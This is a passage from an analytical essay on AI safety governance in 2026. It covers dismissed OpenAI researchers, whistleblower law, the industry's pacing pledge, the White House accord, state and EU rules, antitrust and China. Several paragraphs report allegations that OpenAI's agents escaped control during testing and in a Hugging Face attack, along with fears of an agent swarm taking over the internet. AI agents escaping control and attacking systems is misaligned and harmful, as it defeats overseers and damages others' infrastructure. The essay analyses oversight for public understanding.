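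Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an investigator useful information, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers cannot have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the type of information was crucial and that OpenAI had said too little about it. An independent reviewer could read the messages and, without publishing them, report whether they contained trade secrets.

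Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company told him it fired him, rather than just warning him, because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security. The main official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. OpenAI denies that raising concerns led to his dismissal.

Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they can make other employees more cautious. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Embedded evaluators in particular will learn much less if staff think they could be fired for speaking frankly.

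### Testimony and documents in court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in April 2026. Court witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination, unlike people who write resignation letters. But the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on May 18, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety.

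In a 2022 memo, Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive and later its chief technology officer, complained that the company talked about focus but that its real approach was "do-everything and do it fast" (quoted in Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, 2026). She wrote the memo before the lawsuit and well before she founded a rival company, Thinking Machines. It describes a rushed company, but the quoted criticism is about management and doesn't mention a safety test.

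OpenAI used recorded testimony from Murati and Tasha McCauley, a former board member, to argue that its leaders believed they needed huge outside investment to pursue the mission. If so, OpenAI first sought revenue as a means to its stated goals. The pursuit of revenue could still have come to determine its decisions later, because investors expect a return.

Miller (2026) reports in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that Achiam was among several witnesses who disputed that OpenAI had abandoned safety for profit. Under cross-examination, he confirmed that his shares in the company were worth more than $10 million (American Bazaar, 2026). His stake is a reason for caution about his testimony, but his criticism of OpenAI in October suggests that he does not automatically defend the company.

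In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the case could bring out more internal records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

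These are allegations, and the state complains that OpenAI has given it little beyond public material and redacted messages. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a warning to keep a project on schedule would be direct evidence of commercial pressure, while missing one could be incompetence. Internal messages could show which happened.

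### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people who would never resign or sign a letter. The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask how dangerous AI is, not whether competition changes safety decisions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers in 2022, about 17% of those it contacted. It asked for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%.

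The result shows that Hubinger's estimate is not far outside the range of opinion in the field, but it is not evidence about his employer. It would be more useful to ask staff at each developer, in an anonymous survey, whether they had seen a safety test shortened to meet a launch date in the past year, and whether anyone had objected. The survey would need to include people who work on products, since safety researchers may notice such conflicts more often.

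### Money, careers and selection

Critics of Robinson's essay suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would be sensible, but wealth mainly explains why someone can afford to speak out. Former employees who keep their shares lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value, while people who start or join a competitor may gain.

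People who leave are also more likely to be unhappy than those who stay. Their general opinion of a company is therefore a poor guide to what most employees think, but this bias matters less for factual claims that others can confirm. Leike's complaint about resources holds up well by that standard. An insider's prediction of catastrophe deserves little extra weight, because outsiders can judge the same arguments.

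The testimony against OpenAI is more extensive and specific than that against Anthropic. Anthropic may have behaved better. Its employees may also be slower to object because, as Coxon describes, many of them accept the theory that a careful company has to stay in the race. Someone who believes that will see a rushed decision as regrettable but necessary, and may not think it worth reporting.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

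Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and regularly inform directors.

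The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. METR is not on that list, so this part of the law may not protect what Korbak told METR, even if his account of his dismissal is correct. ABC News does not mention any of the three researchers making a claim under the law.

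The European Union's general whistleblower directive has, since August 2026, protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office runs a confidential channel for such reports. Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public, because American law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. This could matter if a company told investors it had safeguards that it knew it was not using.

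In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. It is hard to tell how often people have used the newer whistleblower protections, because most reports are confidential. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year.

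## The 2026 pledge to slow down and the means of enforcing it

In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers asked the US government to prepare for slowing AI down. Their companies' leaders took up the idea on September 12, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

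Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### What the four leaders promised

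Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies accept embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. The other two depend on competitors and governments, so Anthropic did not promise to slow down on its own.

| Leader | What he said | What he committed his company to |
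|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | "We must slow the pace" of improvement | Embedded evaluators |
| Altman (OpenAI) | "We need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators; no share sale in 2026 |
| Musk (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | The direction is correct, but the details "need working through" | Nothing specific |

Inviting evaluators limits what a company can hide but not how fast it develops AI, so Berkowitz is too generous in writing that the industry's leaders "vowed to limit themselves".

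Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's flotation looks more costly, but it is weak evidence of a sacrifice because it spared the company some pressure from public shareholders without cutting it off from money. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better in private ownership. By the end of September, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

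Late that Saturday, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He suggested that their motive might be regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop", with the congressional elections 51 days away.

His challenge is fair for anything a company can do alone. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, before any agreement existed, so a developer can clearly pause for a few weeks on its own. But a company that refuses a longer pause is not necessarily insincere. As in an assurance game, it may want a limit that applies to everyone because it would lose too much by slowing down alone.

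### What would count as slowing down

Amodei describes pacing as making sure that companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. He says pacing does not mean halting training. Because "adequate" has no number attached, a company could call almost any schedule paced.

METR's measurements could help make it more precise. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizons of public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, though the 27-hour figure was measured on a newer and harder set of tasks.

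Amodei hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The table shows how much slower progress would have to be to add that time, assuming for illustration only that those levels are five doublings away.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time for five doublings | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 18 months | None |
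| 6 months | 4-fold | 30 months | 1 year |
| 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 42 months | 2 years |

Even the slowest of these would look fast to most people, which fits Amodei's remark that progress will still seem fast, but it would be a very large change for the companies. At the current rate, time horizons would have grown by about 70% between the September pledge and December 5.

Public measurements don't show a slowdown yet. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. One of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored nine points higher on the company's index than the model before it. These releases seem inconsistent with Hassabis's endorsement.

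But fast progress in these months doesn't prove that the leaders were insincere. Developers had probably begun work on most of the autumn's models before September 12, and a trend estimated from successive models takes months to reflect a change in policy. Progress might also have been faster without the pledge. The number of releases is an especially poor measure of progress, because a company can release several small variants of one model, or release nothing while its internal models improve quickly.

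These excuses will become less convincing during 2027, when developers will have planned more of their new models after the pledge. Until then, the decisions companies control directly are better evidence of a slowdown than benchmark scores. A developer that is slowing down could wait longer before using a finished model internally, postpone its largest training runs, or move computing power from capabilities to safety. It could also state in advance how quickly it will allow AI to speed up its research, and let an evaluator check.

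### What the companies have done since

In his November essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He also describes voluntary actions towards the five kinds of rule he wants Congress to pass. He calls these actions "first steps" and says the company hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, Anthropic can drop them whenever it chooses.

The most visible step is the pause in general releases of new advanced models that began on November 30. It could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, but it does not directly address Amodei's main reason for slowing down. AI systems speed up research inside the company whether or not customers can use them, and Anthropic had told investors three weeks before the pause that it had met its own threshold for this acceleration. A limit on the internal use of new models would address that reason more directly, but only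 someone inside the company could verify it.

OpenAI's conduct is mixed. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. At its developer conference on September 29, it announced products that would let AI work more persistently and independently, including a personal assistant. While Altman was speaking at the conference, The New York Times reported that some months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff concerns about security.

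OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Supporting a bill carries little risk while Congress is deadlocked, but this one, if passed, would prevent OpenAI from backing out of a promise it had made only days earlier.

Musk proposed a different check three days after the pledge. He called on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn what they can about a competitor's unreleased product.

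### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do

Embedded evaluators are meant to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training and the finished models. Their access would let them see much of what other outsiders miss, such as internal models, shortened tests and requests that managers turned down. Any agreement on pacing would need this kind of access, since nobody can confirm from published documents that a company has slowed its research.

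Under a voluntary arrangement, the company still defines "safe", because the evaluators measure it against its own commitments. If it breaches them and the evaluators report the breach, the penalty is whatever embarrassment follows. The company can also end the arrangement or make its staff reluctant to talk. OpenAI may have done the latter by dismissing three safety researchers.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wants standards for measurement, ways to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find. Otherwise she expects "a checkbox exercise". Pollution audits in Gujarat support her view, since they changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely. Rubio-Licht goes further and argues that a developer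 whose model fails should have to make it safe or not release it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a term for AI that surpasses people.

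Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses a different name for the agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". This is almost certainly the same document, because the six companies, the meeting and the four-part plan match. Reports also differ on whether it has one page or two, apparently because the second page holds the signatures.

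The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls.
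- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acts on them.

The design is sensible, and banks and other large companies use similar layers. The board committee is a useful addition at any company where the auditors' findings would otherwise go no further than the executive responsible for a launch. But none of the layers limits the speed of development, so a company could comply fully without slowing down.

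Each company sets its own controls, and the auditor assesses whether they work. If a company decides its safeguards must stop 90% of attacks, an auditor can confirm that they do without asking whether 90% is enough. The government announced no penalty for breaching the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories also disagree with the administration's allies about what the accord is for. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start, and the text allows for later laws or regulations. Basu reports that Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility", as though no further action were needed.

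The federal government has somewhat more influence before a release. In May 2026, developers agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before and after their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August, the administration and the large developers met to settle a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

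Outsiders cannot assess that framework because the government has not published it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. While the standard remains private, outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe or because they wanted it released. These arrangements still have some force. By mid-July, Axios reported, Washington had twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Developers that depend on the government's goodwill may comply with a request that no law requires them to follow.

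### An industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release. The talks began before the September pledge and grew out of an essay Hassabis published in July. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

FINRA is a better precedent than the phrase "industry self-regulation" suggests. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so companies cannot escape a strict rule by leaving. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules.

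An AI body without that legal support would be much weaker. The companies would still define "safe" together, so none could choose a definition to suit its latest model, and the body's staff would check whether each company met it. But a developer that failed a test could leave the body, and the others would then face the same competition that made them want a common standard.

The largest companies would also have the most influence over the tests. They might choose standards that they already meet but smaller rivals do not, as critics of regulatory capture fear. Giving seats to independent members and publishing the tests would reduce this risk, though some tests for dangerous knowledge must stay secret.

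### State and European laws

Three legal regimes already require developers to manage catastrophic risks or soon will.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who defines "safe" | The developer, in its own framework | The developer, in its own framework | The developer sets risk tiers, following a process in the Code |
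| Who checks | The state attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny compared with the developers' revenue. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum European fine would be around $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's annualised revenue, enough to affect a launch decision. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model.

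A small fine can still matter if it comes with a public finding that the company broke its commitments. That finding could lead to lawsuits or alarm business customers or investors. But because developers write their own frameworks, SB 53 also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Anthropic's old pause commitment would have been riskier to keep in a framework that a state could enforce.

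The first court cases concern the Hugging Face attack. In November, California sued OpenAI for civil penalties and an injunction. Duball describes an earlier class action whose plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against computer intrusion. They also rely on SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. If courts accept that argument, developers will have a much stronger financial reason to contain their models.

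Both suits follow harm that has already happened. No court has yet had to decide whether a developer should have stopped a release because its safeguards fell short of its own threshold. Judges would find that question difficult where the developer's framework uses terms such as "strong argument" or "sufficiently minimize".

Congress could also override state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a costly regime of varying state laws. Federal legislation to replace the state laws is not close to passing. Trump opposes it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

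Amodei wants states to be free to go further than a federal law, and he adds that complying with the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, though he would let Congress override the states on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the federal government, arguing in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that it has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can match. That is a good reason for federal testing, but it does not show that states should be barred from setting stricter rules.

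### Trusts, foundations and shareholders

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares, so they can in principle put the mission ahead of the share price. The company defines "safe", and the Trust's strongest sanction is to replace directors who ignore that definition.

Since Anthropic went public, the founders' special shares have protected the Trust from investors who want faster releases. The shares also make the arrangement depend heavily on seven people whose wealth is tied to the company. The Trust has not yet publicly forced Anthropic to do something its executives opposed, so nobody knows how it would fare in such a conflict.

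Going public may have made Anthropic's mission easier to enforce in one respect, by lowering the stake shareholders need to sue its directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this if they own 2% of the shares in a private company, or $2 million worth in a listed one. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million would have bought about 20,600 shares, whereas 2% of the company would have cost $35 billion.

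Such a suit would still be hard to win, since courts usually give directors a lot of freedom to strike the balance. Few shareholders would want to sue to slow growth, but a small, committed group could now try.

OpenAI agreed to a more direct check when it restructured in October 2025. Under its agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a safety committee of its controlling foundation can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds allow it. The state officials' involvement gives this promise some outside backing. However, the foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's, so the people who would have to stop a launch are also responsible for the business.

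### The antitrust problem

On September 18, six days after the pledge, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

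American antitrust law lets each company decide independently to slow down, even if it expects the others to follow, but forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. The subscribers therefore have to show that four public endorsements amounted to an agreement. This looks difficult, since Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything specific.

A shared limit on the pace of development, with dates and penalties, would have shown much more convincingly that the companies meant to slow down, but it would also have given the plaintiffs much better evidence against them. The companies therefore have a legal incentive to keep their promises vague.

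Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down because racing is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that an argument against competition itself should be made to Congress, and the AI companies would be making a similar argument.

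Many safety measures avoid this antitrust problem because they don't limit output. Companies can share information about attacks, agree on how to test models and admit the same evaluators. Under the White House accord, they will meet regularly to develop standards, but the president's approval doesn't exempt them from the law. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could settle which safety talks are allowed, but a binding limit on the pace of development would probably need legislation.

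### Competition with China

The most common argument against any American slowdown is that Chinese developers would catch up. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China had a similar change of heart in September. Amodei accepts much of the argument, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

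He wants to gain a year or two, but if American companies are six months ahead, a slowdown among democracies alone can gain at most six months. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from an agreement with China.

Amodei favours both. He wants the United States to keep its export controls and supports three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But tighter controls could make a verified agreement harder to negotiate, because China would see them as an attempt to hold it back.

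Competition with China is also a weaker reason for speed than companies sometimes claim. It limits how much they can slow down, but a company with any lead can give up some of it. It does not explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google need to race each other. And since no one can measure the lead precisely, a developer that wants to move faster can always choose a low estimate.

The White House has sent conflicting signals about working with China on AI safety. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, it took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Days later, Trump rejected calls for cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026). A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not let either country check whether the other had slowed down.

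Other governments have so far offered statements of principle. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which the Netherlands published on November 10, describes the risks of frontier models as global risks that no single state or company can manage. To limit the pace of development, governments would have to agree on something they can measure, such as the computing power used in a training run, and let inspectors from a rival country verify it.
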